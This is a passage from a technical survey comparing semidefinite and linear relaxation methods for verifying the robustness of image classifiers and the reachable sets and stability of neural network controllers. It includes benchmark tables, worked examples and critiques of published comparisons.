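The team could now test convolutional networks. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations, and CNN-B has 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. On a P100 graphics processor, each problem took up to 15 minutes for a fully connected network and up to 3 hours for a convolutional one. For an adversarially trained CNN-A on digits at a pixel-wise perturbation of 0.1, SDP-FO verified 87.8% accuracy, compared with 0.4% for the linear program and an upper bound of 95.2%. When the team trained and tested the same architecture at 0.3, SDP-FO verified 43.4% against an upper bound of 80%. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation of 2/255, the gap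 between verified accuracy and the upper bound was 13 points for a CNN-A and 31 points for a CNN-B, and it kept growing on larger networks in preliminary runs.

The semidefinite program's advantage over the linear program depends heavily on training, as three versions of CNN-A on CIFAR-10 show. The first was trained on a mixture of clean images and images attacked at 2.2/255. It classifies 74.2% of clean images correctly, and at 2/255 SDP-FO verifies 39.6% of images and the linear program 5.8%. Doubling the attack size in training lowers clean accuracy to 67.8%, and the two methods verify 47.8% and 26.8%. Training on the larger attacks without clean images lowers clean accuracy to 56.4%, and the methods verify 40.0% and 38.9%, though on different numbers of test images. SDP-FO's advantage shrinks from 34 points to 21 and then to 1, so someone free to retrain can avoid the semidefinite program,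 but clean accuracy falls by 18 points across these versions.

One baseline in the 2020 comparison is too low. For an attack-trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it lists a verified accuracy of 34.4% for an exact mixed-integer solver, a number taken from Salman and colleagues. But 34.4% is the share of digits that were misclassified or left unproved, so the solver's verified accuracy was 65.6%. SDP-FO's 79.2% is still higher, but by 14 points instead of 45.

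The team also verified a property that is quadratic in the output of a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a short code and rebuild them with a decoder. The property was that small changes to the code never push the squared error of the rebuilt digit above a threshold. SDP-FO's results stayed close to the attack's for changes of up to about 0.1 standard deviations, and it verified the property for changes roughly 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could. Interval arithmetic is the weakest baseline available, so the factor of 50 is little evidence of how bound propagation would do. Each problem took up to seven hours.

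### Cuts and splitting inside the semidefinite program, 2021 to 2023

*Efficient neural network verification via layer-based semidefinite relaxations and linear cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) reformulates the program, replacing its one large matrix with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. This is possible because the ReLU conditions only link neighbouring layers. If the small matrices agree where they overlap, a standard theorem guarantees that they fit together into one large positive semidefinite matrix, so the replacement loses no tightness.

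The linear cuts make up for a known weakness of quadratic constraints on single neurons. Suppose a neuron's input z runs from −5 to 1. The triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum output, 1, but the semidefinite program without the cuts gives 1.125. It can put equal weight on an input of about 2.23 with output 2.12 and an input of about −1.73 with output 0.13, because the quadratic range constraint only has to hold on average. Adding the chord, y ≤ (z + 5)/6, restores the exact value because the average input is still at most 1. A program with the chords is never looser than the triangle relaxation with the same ranges, and it keeps the coupling between neurons.

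Lan, Lomuscio and Zheng added further linear cuts in 2022. Multiplying two valid linear inequalities gives a quadratic one, which becomes linear once the program treats products of activations as separate variables. For instance, multiplying y ≥ 0 by the chord condition for a range from l to u, then using y² = yz, gives y² ≤ uy. This cut by itself also brings the bound in the example down to 1. The number of possible products grows with the square of the number of inequalities, which is the same difficulty as with DeepSDP's pair constraints.

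In 2023 Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio combined a semidefinite relaxation with branch-and-bound. Once a case fixes every neuron's sign, only a linear program remains, so the search eventually closes the gap. With tighter bounds the search needs fewer cases, but if each took 25 minutes, as with the 2018 solver, even 100 cases would take about 42 hours.

### A low-rank solver for Euclidean balls

Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, reduce the number of unknowns instead. For a digit classifier with 200 ReLUs, the semidefinite matrix has close to a million entries. They write it as UUᵀ, where U has the same number of rows but only r columns, and r never exceeded 10 in their experience. Any such product is positive semidefinite. This factorization makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver can stop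 at a point that is only locally optimal.

Their algorithm checks for this as follows:

1. Solve the problem for a small r with a standard local solver, and keep its multipliers.
2. Build the S-procedure matrix from those multipliers and compute its smallest eigenvalue.
3. If that eigenvalue is essentially zero, the bound is as tight as the full semidefinite program's, so return it.
4. If it is clearly negative, add a column to U. The corresponding eigenvector gives a direction in which the new problem improves. Start again from there.

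Stopping early loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because a negative eigenvalue only subtracts its size times R² from the bound, where R² is a limit on the squared length of v. If some of the doubtful BM-Full proofs mentioned earlier are invalid, the cause is more likely a value of R that is too small or a numerical error in the neuron ranges than an early stop. Although a low-rank problem can be tighter than the semidefinite program, the certified bound is never better than the full program's, because the proof uses multipliers that all ranks share.

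Chiu and Zhang tested the three small networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that Salman and colleagues had used to measure the limit of linear relaxations. Their main comparison used Euclidean balls, though the networks had been trained with pixel-wise perturbations or none. The stronger version of their method, BM-Full, also uses neuron ranges from a linear program. On the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, BM-Full proved 76.2% of 1,000 digits robust, against an upper bound of 77.4%. The best possible triangle relaxation proved 20.9%, and α,β-CROWN proved 67.2% with 300 seconds per digit.

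α,β-CROWN was the strongest linear method in any of these comparisons, but it did not run on its usual hardware. Chiu and Zhang describe only one machine, an Apple laptop with an M1 chip. α,β-CROWN relies on bounding many cases in parallel, so a large graphics processor would let it search further in the same 300 seconds. BM-Full also ran on the laptop, but it would probably gain less from such hardware because it relies on a general-purpose solver.

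### The measurements together

The table gives verified accuracy in percent. "Triangles" is a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation without splitting. The last column gives results from an exact solver for the pixel-wise rows and from α,β-CROWN for the Euclidean rows, with the average time per image. An asterisk marks a result from a different paper, which used a different machine and time limit and possibly different images.

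| Network, perturbation | Ceiling | Semidefinite | Triangles | Exact or splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SDR, pixel-wise, about 25 min** | | | | |
| 500, gradient-trained, 0.1 | 85 | 80 | 3 | 70* |
| 500, LP-trained, 0.1 | 82 | 80 | 78 | – |
| 200-100-50, attack-trained, 0.1 | 91 | 82 | 0 | – |
| **SDP-FO, pixel-wise, up to 15 min** | | | | |
| 500, gradient-trained, 0.1 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.5 | 69.2* |
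| 500, LP-trained, 0.1 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 | – |
| 200-100-50, attack-trained, 0.1 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 | – |
| 100-100, attack-trained, 0.1 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 33.2 | 65.6* |
| 100-100, normal training, 0.05 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 | 6.0* |
| **SDP-FO, pixel-wise, up to 3 h** | | | | |
| MNIST CNN-A, attack-trained, 0.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 | – |
| CIFAR CNN-A, mixed, 2/255 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 | – |
| CIFAR CNN-A, mixed, larger attacks, 2/255 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 | – |
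| CIFAR CNN-B, attack-trained, 2/255 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 | – |
| CIFAR CNN-B, larger attacks, 2/255 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 | – |
| **BM-Full, Euclidean, 47 to 218 s** | | | | |
| 100-100, attack-trained, 1.0 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 20.9 | 67.2 (24 s) |
| 100-100, attack-trained, 1.5 | 47.1 | 41.1 | 1.1 | 24.8 (138 s) |
| 100-100, LP-trained, 1.0 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 64.1 (10 s) |
| 100-100, LP-trained, 1.5 | 50.5 | 39.1 | 2.3 | 31.6 (64 s) |
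| 100-100, normal training, 0.3 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 72.8 | 79.7 (23 s) |
| 100-100, normal training, 0.7 | 48.5 | 38.1 | 3.7 | 12.4 (253 s) |

The first two groups contain the same three networks at the same perturbation size, yet the triangle relaxation certifies 3% of digits on the gradient-trained network in 2018 and 39.5% in 2020. Different test digits cannot explain a gap that large, and neither can different neuron ranges, because interval arithmetic already gives exact ranges for a single hidden layer. One possible reason is the input set. The 2018 box extends 0.1 to either side of each pixel value, and clipping it to valid pixel values would halve the interval for the many black pixels in a digit image. Whatever the cause, the sizes of the advantages in the two papers are not comparable, although the ranking is the same.

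Splitting closes much of the gap between the triangle relaxation and the semidefinite program. On the attack-trained network at radius 1.0, α,β-CROWN recovers 46 of the 55 points between them in about half BM-Full's time. At larger radii it falls further behind and takes longer than BM-Full on two of the three networks. The table has no comparable run for pixel-wise perturbations, where the exact solver solves a mixed-integer program on CPUs and is not a modern GPU verifier.

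### Borrowed neuron ranges

The semidefinite results also depend on linear methods, because the program needs a range for every neuron. Suppose a neuron's input z has an average of μ and an average square of s². The condition y² = yz, which holds on average, says that y − z/2 has an average square of s²/4. The average output can then be as high as

(μ + s)/2.

If z does not vary, s equals |μ| and the bound equals the correct output. The bound loosens as the program lets z vary more. A range from l to u limits this variation through s² ≤ (l + u)μ − lu. At μ = 1, the average output can reach 1.62 for a range from −1 to 3, as found earlier, and 2.56 for a range from −3 to 5, though the true output at z = 1 is 1 in both cases.

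Raghunathan and colleagues found that without range constraints in the hidden layers, SDR left more than 90% of the digits unverified. DeepSDP's basic ReLU description lacks these constraints, which is a reason for caution about its results on random networks. The method used to compute the ranges also matters. On the 200-100-50 network, SDP-FO verified 83.0% of the digits with ranges from interval arithmetic and 91.2% with ranges from CROWN, where the upper bound was 93.4%. For the low-rank solver, ranges from a linear program raised the verified share from 18.7% to 38.1% on the normally trained network at radius 0.7, but only from 39.2% to 41.1% on the attack-trained network at radius 1.5.

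In principle, the semidefinite program could compute its own, tighter ranges by solving two programs per neuron, one for each end of the range. On the 200-100-50 network, the first layer's ranges are already exact, which leaves 150 neurons and 300 programs. At the 2018 solver's 25 minutes per program, a single digit would take 125 hours, or somewhat less because the programs for earlier layers are smaller. Chiu and colleagues give this computing time as a reason why full semidefinite programs struggle on deep networks. SDP-FO took its ranges from plain CROWN, so its pixel-wise results might improve with ranges tuned by α-CROWN.

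### When the relaxation is exact

The theory explains why the relaxation does best with one hidden layer, but even there it is not always exact. Zhang's attack problem is to find the input nearest to a starting point x̂ whose output is within a tolerance ρ of a target ẑ. For one neuron with x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, a tolerance of ρ = 0.4 requires ReLU(x) ≥ 0.6. The nearest such input is 0.6, at a distance of 1.6, and the semidefinite program finds this distance. With ρ = 0.8 the nearest input is 0.2, at a distance of 1.2, but the program returns only 1.04. It puts equal weight on x = −1.03 and x = 0.47 and assigns them the outputs −0.01 and 0.49. The first input is so close to −1 that the root-mean-square distance of the two falls below the true minimum of 1.2.

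Zhang proves that for ẑ = 1 and x̂ ≤ 0, the relaxation is loose exactly when ρ lies between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1. For x̂ = −1, as here, that range is 0.5 to 1. He represents the program's averages as vectors, which turns the relaxation into projecting a point onto a hyperbola. The relaxation is exact only if the projection lands on the hyperbola's main axis.

For a whole hidden layer, Zhang's theorem requires a starting point that is not too far from the target and a tolerance less than half the smallest target activation, or smaller still if the weight matrix is close to singular. Every neuron is then on for every input that meets the target, so the network is linear over all acceptable inputs, and the theorem shows that the relaxation is tight. This result is nontrivial because x̂ can lie where neurons are off. But the theorem does not cover the hard classification problems, in which many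 neurons could be on or off at the solution.

Adding a second layer can make the relaxation inexact even when that layer doesn't change the network's output. ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals ReLU(x), so the example with ρ = 0.4 still has a true answer of 1.6, but the bound falls to 1.43 with two layers in the program. The first layer's output can now vary on average, as the input does, and that variation loosens the second layer's quadratic condition. Zhang's experiments show the same loss of exactness on trained digit classifiers. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the relaxation of a convolutional network had a success rate of 100% for the first layer alone and 0% for two or more layers.

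Azuma and colleagues study DeepSDP, whose problem is closer to classification because it bounds the output over a given input set. Two of their exact cases, the single neuron and the box in which each input feeds its own neuron, have no coupling to exploit, and the triangles are also exact there. The semidefinite program can even be worse than the triangles. A short calculation shows that its upper bound on a single unstable neuron's output is exact only if |l| ≤ 3u, which fails for the range from −5 to 1. The remaining case is the Euclidean ball, where the earlier six-neuron example is an exception.

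Certifying robustness requires much less than an exact relaxation. To prove that an image keeps its label, the bound only has to have the correct sign, and SDP-FO achieved this for 87.8% of digits on a network with three hidden layers. The theory predicts that the relaxation gap will grow with depth, but not how many images this will affect.

### Against the linear verifiers of 2025 and 2026

The full semidefinite relaxation still has an advantage over a single triangle relaxation, and the table shows how low the triangle optimum can be on trained networks. But verifiers from 2025 or 2026 also use cuts and splitting.

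For pixel-wise perturbations, those additions have probably reversed the ranking, putting linear methods ahead of semidefinite ones. In the 2021 paper on β-CROWN, Wang and colleagues report higher verified accuracy than semidefinite verifiers, which are typically tighter, in about a thousandth of the time. That comparison comes from the linear method's developers and predates the cuts and clipping their verifier now uses. No semidefinite tool entered the 2025 or 2026 contests, so they provide no further evidence. For quadratic properties such as the autoencoder's, the published advantage of semidefinite methods is over interval arithmetic, so the size of their advantage over current methods is unknown.

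For Euclidean-ball perturbations on networks of about 200 ReLUs, full semidefinite programs still clearly outperformed linear verifiers with splitting. Their main competitor there is now the semidefinite version of bound propagation. With splitting, its verified accuracy on one such network was within one percentage point of the upper bound given by attacks.

The dispute could be settled on networks that already exist. The attack-trained CNN-B would be the most informative, because SDP-FO left 31 points open on it, and the attack-trained 200-100-50 network would show whether the methods agree where the semidefinite bound is nearly tight. Both methods should be given the same images, input set, treatment of pixel limits, and neuron ranges tuned by α-CROWN. They should run on the same graphics processor, with time limits of five minutes and three hours per image, and the linear verifier should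 be free to split for the full time. The semidefinite solver should finish with an exact eigenvalue computation, so that its bounds are valid, and should also be run once with the chords added. Each network should be tested with both a box and a ball as the input set. The 2026 experiments of Chiu and colleagues include CIFAR-10 classifiers called CNN-A-Adv, which seem to be those of the 2020 study, but test them only with Euclidean perturbations. Running a current linear verifier on them with pixel-wise perturbations would fill part of the gap with little new work.

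## Neural network controllers: reachable sets and stability regions

Semidefinite programs are hard to solve for image classifiers because classifiers have so many neurons, but controllers are much smaller. A network that steers a vehicle may have two layers of 32 neurons and six inputs, which a general-purpose semidefinite solver can handle. Tightness also matters more in a feedback loop, where errors compound from step to step. Quadratic constraints come from control theory and should be best suited to controllers.

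### Reach-SDP

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, extend DeepSDP from a network alone to a network that controls a linear system,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + c,

where x is the state, u is the command from the network, and the matrices A and B and the vector c are known. Starting from a set of possible initial states, the method bounds the set at each step from the set at the step before:

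1. Describe the current set with quadratic constraints, as DeepSDP describes its input set.
2. Describe the controller's ReLUs with the three conditions per neuron and the constraints on pairs of neurons.
3. Add the actuator limits. Clipping a command to a range is the same as passing it through two more ReLU layers, so the same constraints cover it.
4. Write the next state in terms of the same long vector of states and activations. For a chosen direction a, use the S-procedure to find the smallest b that proves aᵀxₜ₊₁ ≤ b.

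Repeating step 4 for several directions gives a polygon around the next set. The program can also search directly for the smallest enclosing ellipsoid.

Step 4 matters because it keeps the link between the state and the command. Suppose the state is a single number between −1 and 1, the system is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, and the controller computes uₜ = −xₜ/2. The next state is xₜ/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that bounds the command separately finds that uₜ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding this range to the range of xₜ gives −1.5 to 1.5. The computed set becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step, although the true set halves.

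Hu and colleagues tested Reach-SDP on two systems. The first was a double integrator, a point mass whose position and velocity respond to a commanded acceleration between −1 and 1. They trained a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons to imitate a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by solving an optimisation problem over the next few steps. The starting set had positions from 2.5 to 3 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. They used Reach-SDP to prove that every state in this set comes within 0.25 of the origin in both coordinates after six steps, without violating the limits on position and velocity. With eight directions per step, the proof takes 48 semidefinite programs, each with a matrix of 20 rows.

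The second system was a quadrotor with six states (position and velocity in three dimensions) and a controller with two layers of 32 neurons. The starting set was a small ellipsoid, with half-axes of 0.05 in position and 0.01 in velocity. Hu and colleagues used Reach-SDP to prove that the quadrotor is in a goal box after ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The matrix has 77 rows, and the ellipsoidal version needs one program per step. In the plots, the enclosures lie close to the exact sets, but Hu and colleagues give no running times and do not compare Reach-SDP with other methods.

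### Linear bounds with a divided starting set

The comparison came a year later, from the linear side. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace the semidefinite program with CROWN. A backward pass through the controller gives two linear functions of the state, one above and one below each command. For a direction a, the method puts one of them in place of each command, by the sign rule that bound propagation uses at each neuron. The result is a bound of the form

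aᵀxₜ₊₁ ≤ mᵀxₜ + n,

which the method maximises over the current set. Because the command is now a linear function of the state, the two can cancel. For the controller u = −x/2 above, the method gives the exact answer.

These bounds are looser than Reach-SDP's, so the team uses some of the time it saves to split the starting set into 16 cells. It follows each cell separately and takes the union of the results. The longer journal paper, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021), repeats the experiment with faster code.

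Both papers measure error as the area of the proven set divided by the area of the smallest axis-aligned rectangle around sampled states, minus 1. An error of 207 therefore means that the proven set has 208 times the area of the rectangle, so its sides are about 14 times as long on average. The table covers the double integrator over five steps with a controller of two layers of 5 neurons. The errors presumably refer to the last step.

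| Method | Conference: time (s) | Conference: error | Journal: time (s) | Journal: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 | 19.35 | 670.26 | 12 |
| Linear bounds | 0.63 | 848 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Linear bounds, 16 cells | 9.87 | 19.87 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Commands bounded first, with CROWN | – | – | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Commands bounded first, with intervals and splitting | – | – | 0.888 | 70,218 |

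The methods in the last two rows discard the command's dependence on the state. Their errors are 44 to more than 400 times as large as the error of the linear method that keeps it, even though one of them uses the same CROWN bounds on the network.

In their conference paper, Everett and colleagues claim that their linear method gives sets ten times tighter than Reach-SDP's in half the time, and in their journal paper they claim five times tighter in 1/150 of the time. Both claims compare linear bounds on 16 cells with a semidefinite program on the whole starting set. Everett and colleagues state that Reach-SDP does not divide the set, and they include the divided version in their table. With both methods on 16 cells, the errors in the conference paper are nearly identical (19.35 and 19.87), and the linear method is 35 times faster. In the journal paper, the semidefinite program is clearly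 tighter, with an error of 12 against 34, though they describe the two as similar. Its proven area is 2.7 times smaller, or about 1.6 times smaller per side, but the linear method is about 2,500 times faster.

The semidefinite relaxation is at least as tight as the linear one when both are applied to the same set, but the linear method can divide a two-dimensional starting set into cells and bound each one separately. In the 42.57 seconds that Reach-SDP spent on the whole set, the linear method could have processed about 2,600 cells, enough for a 50-by-50 grid.

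### What changed between the two papers

Between the two papers, the ratio of Reach-SDP's time to the divided linear method's time rose from 2 to 162. One cause is that the linear method can replace the solver with a formula when the current set is a box or a ball, because the maximum of mᵀx + n then has the closed form that bound propagation uses in its last step. In a separate test, Everett and colleagues ran the 16 cells both ways. The solver took 3.3 seconds and the formula took 0.265 seconds, 12.5 times faster, and both produced the same sets.

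That leaves a factor of about 6 to explain. The linear method with a solver was already three times faster than in the conference paper, perhaps because of better code and a desktop rather than laptop processor. Reach-SDP's time doubled despite the faster processor. The closed form is therefore the largest cause of the change, but part of the new reported speedup comes from a slower semidefinite baseline.

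The formula returns the same sets, so it cannot explain why the errors changed. The linear errors nearly doubled, while the error of the divided semidefinite program fell by more than a third. The journal version models the actuator limit as two extra ReLU layers, and the team warns that relaxing them can add looseness. This might explain the larger linear errors, but not the improvement in the semidefinite program.

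Reach-SDP's times also look high for such small problems. It solved 20 programs, one for each of four sides at each of five steps, and each took one to two seconds for a matrix of about 15 rows. Much of that time is probably overhead from the general modelling software that sets up each program, which also made the linear programs 12 times slower than the formula. A dedicated implementation of the semidefinite programs could be considerably faster, though hardly 2,500 times faster.

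A tighter reachable set does not always allow a method to prove more. In the conference paper, the task was to show that the state ends in a goal region after five steps and avoids a forbidden region on the way. Every method succeeded except the linear bounds on the undivided set. An error of 206 was small enough for the proof. Dividing the semidefinite program's starting set gave a tighter result but took 17 times as long and did not change the outcome.

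### Deeper and larger controllers

To test the effect of depth, the team trained controllers with one to ten hidden layers of 5 neurons each for the same double integrator. Reach-SDP's time rose to more than 800 seconds at ten layers, while the linear method stayed below 0.75 seconds at every depth. Both papers report linear-method times of 0.6 to 0.74 seconds, but the journal's table gives 0.017 seconds for the two-layer network. The journal's depth figures therefore seem to predate the formula, and the gap between the two methods would now be wider.

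Neither paper gives errors for these deeper controllers. The DeepSDP comparison showed that linear bounds loosen much faster with depth than semidefinite bounds on random networks, so a ten-layer controller should show this loss of tightness. The test shows only that linear bounds remain fast at that depth, as expected.

Only the linear method has results on larger systems. Everett and colleagues bounded the reachable sets of the six-state quadrotor over 12 steps in 0.11 seconds, using a controller with two layers of 32 neurons. They allowed for bounded sensor noise and disturbances, which the published form of Reach-SDP does not cover. They also bounded a 270-state model of a space-station component in about 25 seconds. For both systems, the paper plots the sets around sampled trajectories but gives no error values, and it does not run Reach-SDP on either. The direct comparison between the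 two methods therefore covers only a controller with ten hidden neurons and two inputs.

The journal paper itself also uses a semidefinite relaxation when the system is nonlinear. For a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force includes a cubic term, it keeps the linear bounds for the network and relaxes the polynomial terms with a semidefinite program, so the two relaxations can be chosen separately. The size of the program's matrix depends on the number of states and polynomial terms, so a larger controller does not enlarge it. The resulting sets contain the sampled states over six steps, but Everett and colleagues describe them as relatively loose.

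### How much of the error comes from the boxes

Much of the error in the table may come from the rectangles used between steps rather than from how either method treats neurons. As the team ran them, both methods enclose the reachable set in an axis-aligned rectangle after every step and start the next step from that rectangle. A linear controller isolates this error because it needs no relaxation.

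Near the origin, where no limit is active, the model predictive controller that the networks imitate reduces to

u = −0.43x₁ − 1.03x₂.

This example ignores the actuator limit and starts from all states whose position and velocity both lie between −1 and 1. After five steps, the true reachable set extends only 0.020 from the origin in position and 0.044 in velocity. If each step is computed exactly but the result is enclosed in a rectangle before the next step, the rectangle after five steps extends 1.23 in position and 0.55 in velocity, and it hardly changes with further steps. Its area is about 760 times that of the smallest rectangle around the true set.

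Cutting the starting square into 16 smaller squares and following each one reduces this factor to about 62, because the rectangles around the small squares are a quarter of the size in each direction. Dividing the square removes most of an error that both methods share, which would explain why their results are so close when both use it. These figures are in the same range as the errors in the table, but they do not transfer directly to the actual controllers, which start farther out, where the actuator limit matters.

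Both routes can avoid the rectangles. Reach-SDP can compute ellipses, which stay exact from one step to the next under this controller because a linear map turns an ellipse into another ellipse. The conference and journal papers both mention that the team implemented only the polygon version of Reach-SDP. This leaves out the ellipse version, which might have done much better without division.

On the linear side, the remedy is to keep expressing the current state in terms of the initial state. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, represent each set as

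c + Az, plus a remainder interval,

where z is the initial state together with time. For the linear controller above, the matrix A after five steps is simply the product of the five one-step matrices, and the enclosure is exact. CROWN supplies the linear bounds on the networks, and Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error interval, describe the physics between control updates. The calculation runs in batches on a graphics processor, fast enough for the planner to use the sets while it chooses its actions. Shen and Chou report experiments on pushing objects and flying a quadrotor, some of them on real hardware, and on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

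### Why division works in two dimensions

Splitting each coordinate into four intervals gives 16 cells for the double integrator and 4,096 for the six-state quadrotor. At 0.11 seconds per cell, the quadrotor would take about seven and a half minutes, which is practical. For the model with 270 states, halving every coordinate once would produce about 10⁸¹ cells.

The growth in the number of cells depends on how many uncertain coordinates matter. A larger controller makes each cell slower to process but does not add cells, whereas extra unstable neurons can multiply the subproblems when a verifier splits by sign. Input division therefore suits controllers that read a few measured quantities.

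The journal paper also includes an uneven partitioning scheme, which first simulates trajectories, then repeatedly bisects the cell whose proven set extends farthest beyond the simulated states. It stops refining a cell once that cell's proven set lies inside the simulated range. This saves computation when a few cells cause most of the looseness, but helps little if all coordinates contribute.

A semidefinite program on the whole starting set should compare better with linear relaxations as the number of states rises, because splitting the set into smaller pieces for the relaxations comes to require too much computation. The six-state quadrotor would be a good system on which to look for the crossover. Hu and colleagues and Everett and colleagues both used controllers of the same size for it, but none of these papers compares the two methods on the same controller and starting set.

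### The competition for closed loops

The annual ARCH workshop runs a friendly competition for tools that verify systems with neural network controllers. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists five participating tools, and the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four.

| Tool | Year | Treatment of the network |
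|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2024, 2026 | Polynomial zonotopes, with automatic refinement |
| CROWN-Reach | 2024, 2026 | CROWN and α-CROWN, with branch-and-bound over the states |
| JuliaReach | 2024, 2026 | Zonotopes |
| NNV | 2024 | Star sets |
| GoTube | 2024 | Optimisation over sampled trajectories, with a statistical guarantee |
| immrax | 2026 | CROWN, with intervals or polytopes |

None of the tool descriptions mention semidefinite programming. The twelve benchmarks include cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance, pendulums, an aeroplane, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre. Most controllers have between about 100 and 500 hidden neurons. The quadrotor benchmark has twelve states, three layers of 64 neurons and a five-second horizon with 50 control updates. Six of its states start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. This starting set is much larger than the ellipsoid in the Reach-SDP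 experiment.

In 2026, CORA proved 14 of 23 instances (one of them for a smaller starting set than the benchmark specifies), found violations in 7 and left 2 open. The quadrotor took 33 seconds. Training also affects verification time in closed loops. For a robot navigating around an obstacle, CORA took 2.3 seconds on a controller that its developers had trained with sets of states, and 412 seconds, with repeated splitting, on a controller of the same size with standard training.

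As in the contest for standalone networks, the absence of semidefinite tools is weak evidence about tightness. The organisers state that they do not aim to rank tools and that some compromises in the choice of benchmarks favour certain tools. Reach-SDP also cannot handle most of the benchmarks, because it requires the physical system to be linear and in discrete time, while nearly all of these systems are nonlinear and in continuous time. Much of the machinery in the participating tools, such as Taylor models, handles the physical system.

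Four years after Reach-SDP, and again after six, nobody entered a tool that combines a semidefinite treatment of the controller with nonlinear physics, which suggests that the combination sees little practical use. Matrix size alone would not have prevented an entry at these network sizes, since the quadrotor's 192 hidden neurons give a matrix of roughly 200 rows.

The docking benchmark comes closest to the setting of Reach-SDP. It has linear dynamics, four states, and a controller with two layers of 256 tanh neurons. CORA could not verify it because the reachable set it computed grew out of control over the 40-second horizon, although the simulated trajectories appeared stable. A semidefinite program would have about 520 rows and would have to rely on the looser sector description of tanh, but a tighter treatment of the loop could visibly improve the result on this published problem.

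### From a fixed number of steps to all time

Every specification in the ARCH competition ends at a fixed time, at most 40 seconds after the start, but a controller that balances a pendulum should keep it upright indefinitely. A system's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it returns to its target state. A proof of stability shows that this set contains some region around the target.

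Reachable sets can supply part of such a proof. If the set after N steps lies inside the starting set, the same argument applies to the next N steps, so the system never leaves the sets already computed, though it may not converge to the target. Hu and colleagues suggest certifying sets that the system never leaves by working backwards from a target set to the states that lead into it. Everett and colleagues developed a linear version. They first find all states from which some allowed command could reach the target, then bound the controller linearly over that region. They keep only the states for which every command between the two linear bounds leads into the target, which gives a guaranteed subset of the true set. On the double integrator, a coarse grid left clear gaps in this subset, and finer grids filled most of them.

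The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V decreases at every step from every state with V ≤ c except the target, those states can never leave the region V ≤ c, and under mild conditions they converge to the target. An inequality about a single step therefore proves stability for all time. Quadratic constraints fit most naturally here, because when V(x) = xᵀPx the decrease is also a quadratic condition.

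A small example shows how the S-procedure proves it. Take a system with one state,

xₜ₊₁ = 1.25x − y,  y = x clipped to the range from −1 to 1.

A network with two ReLUs computes this controller exactly, since y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. The state grows by a quarter at each step without control, but with control it shrinks to a quarter of its value as long as |x| ≤ 1. Outside that range, the command stays at its limit of ±1. At |x| = 4 the next state has magnitude 5 − 1 = 4, and from any start with larger magnitude the state diverges. The true region of attraction is therefore |x| < 4.

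Let V = x². The clipped value y always lies between 0 and x, which gives the constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0. This constraint alone proves nothing, because it also allows y = 0, and the system is unstable without control. The proof needs a local constraint. For |x| ≤ 2, the command y is at least half as large as x, so (y − x/2)(x − y) ≥ 0. Then

x² − xₜ₊₁² = (13/48)x² + (2/3)y² + (5/3)(y − x/2)(x − y).

This identity holds for any x and y, and the multiplier on the constraint is 5/3. For |x| ≤ 2, every term on the right is nonnegative, and the first is positive unless x = 0. V therefore decreases at every step until x reaches zero, and every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 2 converges to zero. The same method works with the local constraint on |x| ≤ r for every r below 4, so in this case it recovers the whole region.

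Yin, Seiler and Arcak developed this approach for controllers with several layers, with a local sector for each neuron and an ellipsoid as the proven region. The calculation has no time steps, and its matrix needs one row for each state and each neuron. A controller like the quadrotor's, with six states and 64 neurons, needs about 70 rows. A solve time of minutes is acceptable because the proof holds for all time rather than for ten steps.

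### The shape of the proven region

In higher dimensions, an ellipsoid can miss most of the true region of attraction. For n independent copies of the one-state system, the true region is the cube where every |xᵢ| < 4. A quadratic V can only certify an ellipsoid, and the largest ellipsoid in a cube is the ball that touches its faces. The ball covers 79% of the square for two copies, 8% of the cube for six copies and 0.03% for twelve. Better multipliers can't reduce this loss because it comes from the choice of a quadratic V.

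The function V = max |xᵢ| proves stability on the entire cube. It is piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can compute it, but it does not fit into the matrix inequality above. A verifier based on linear bounds handles it easily. The controller, the system and V form one larger network, and the verifier must prove that V is smaller at the next step than it is now for all states in the region. Branch-and-bound can divide the region until the verifier proves this on every piece. Yang and colleagues (2024) use this approach, training a controller together with a Lyapunov function and checking the result with α,β-CROWN. The contest problems on which clipping more than halved the running time are of this kind.

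Splitting has a weakness at the target, where V is zero both now and at the next step. The decrease there is also zero, so any looseness in the bound makes the proof fail on the piece that contains the target. In the one-state example, a piece from h to 2h is easy to verify for any small h, because V drops from at least h² to at most h²/4. Such pieces can get arbitrarily close to zero but never cover it, so a verifier stops at some small radius and uses a different argument inside. Close to the target the clipping is inactive and the controller is linear, so a standard linear stability test suffices. The same holds for most ReLU controllers as long as no neuron switches exactly at the target.

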